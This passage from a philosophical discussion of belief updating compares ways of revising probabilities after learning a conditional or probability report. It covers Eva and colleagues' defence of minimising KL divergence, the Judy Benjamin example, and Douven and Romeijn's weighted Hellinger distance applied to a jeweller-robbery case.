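Eva and colleagues favour minimising $D(q\|p)$, which gives the popular answer. They argue that people should choose, among the beliefs that meet the constraint, those that their prior beliefs expect to be most accurate. Under the logarithmic score, this means minimising $D(q\|p)$. They add that no other f-divergence arises in this way from a strictly proper score, meaning a score under which people always expect their own probabilities to do best. The answer depends on the direction of the divergence, and McCutcheon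 (2019) notes in *Eva, Hartmann and Rad on Kullback-Leibler Minimization* that an earlier version of their paper used a similar approach to defend the entropic answer.

The argument depends on the logarithmic score and on using the prior to evaluate its possible replacements. With the quadratic score, the same reasoning would give Blue a probability of 0.556. The prior also still divides Red equally between its two areas, an opinion Judy has just given up. One can defend using the prior on the grounds that she has no other opinions to judge by, but the same is true of anyone who learns an expected value, and for a die that reasoning gives a different answer from maximum entropy.

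Minimising $D(q\|p)$ also fails when the reported probability is 1. The divergence is then infinite for every distribution that satisfies the report, because each excludes an outcome with a positive prior, so there is no minimum to select. This contradicts Eva and colleagues' statement that every f-divergence, including $D(q\|p)$, agrees with conditioning in this case. If one adds conditioning as a separate rule here, the probability of Blue jumps from 1/2 to 2/3 as the reported probability reaches 1, the discontinuity that Williams's argument was meant to exclude.

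Douven and Romeijn do not recommend $D(q\|p)$ for every conditional. In another of their examples, someone has shot and robbed a jeweller. Kate thinks Henry may be the robber but strongly doubts that he would shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate should not keep the probability of the "if" clause fixed, as Judy does. She should become less confident that Henry is the robber, and her probability that he is the shooter should stay low.

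To cover both cases, Douven and Romeijn give each term of the Hellinger distance a weight, which is larger for opinions that the person is more reluctant to change. In one example, the initial probabilities are 0.8 that Henry is the robber and 0.2 that he is the shooter, and the new constraint is odds of three to one that he shot the jeweller if he robbed him. With equal weights, the probabilities become 0.71 and 0.68. With weights of 100 on the outcomes in which Henry is the shooter, they become 0.13 and 0.20. Douven and Romeijn accept that choosing the weights may be a matter of judgement, with no further rule to guide it. Judy would have to make that judgement by asking how the officer came to know the odds, and once she had a definite answer she could use Bayes's rule.
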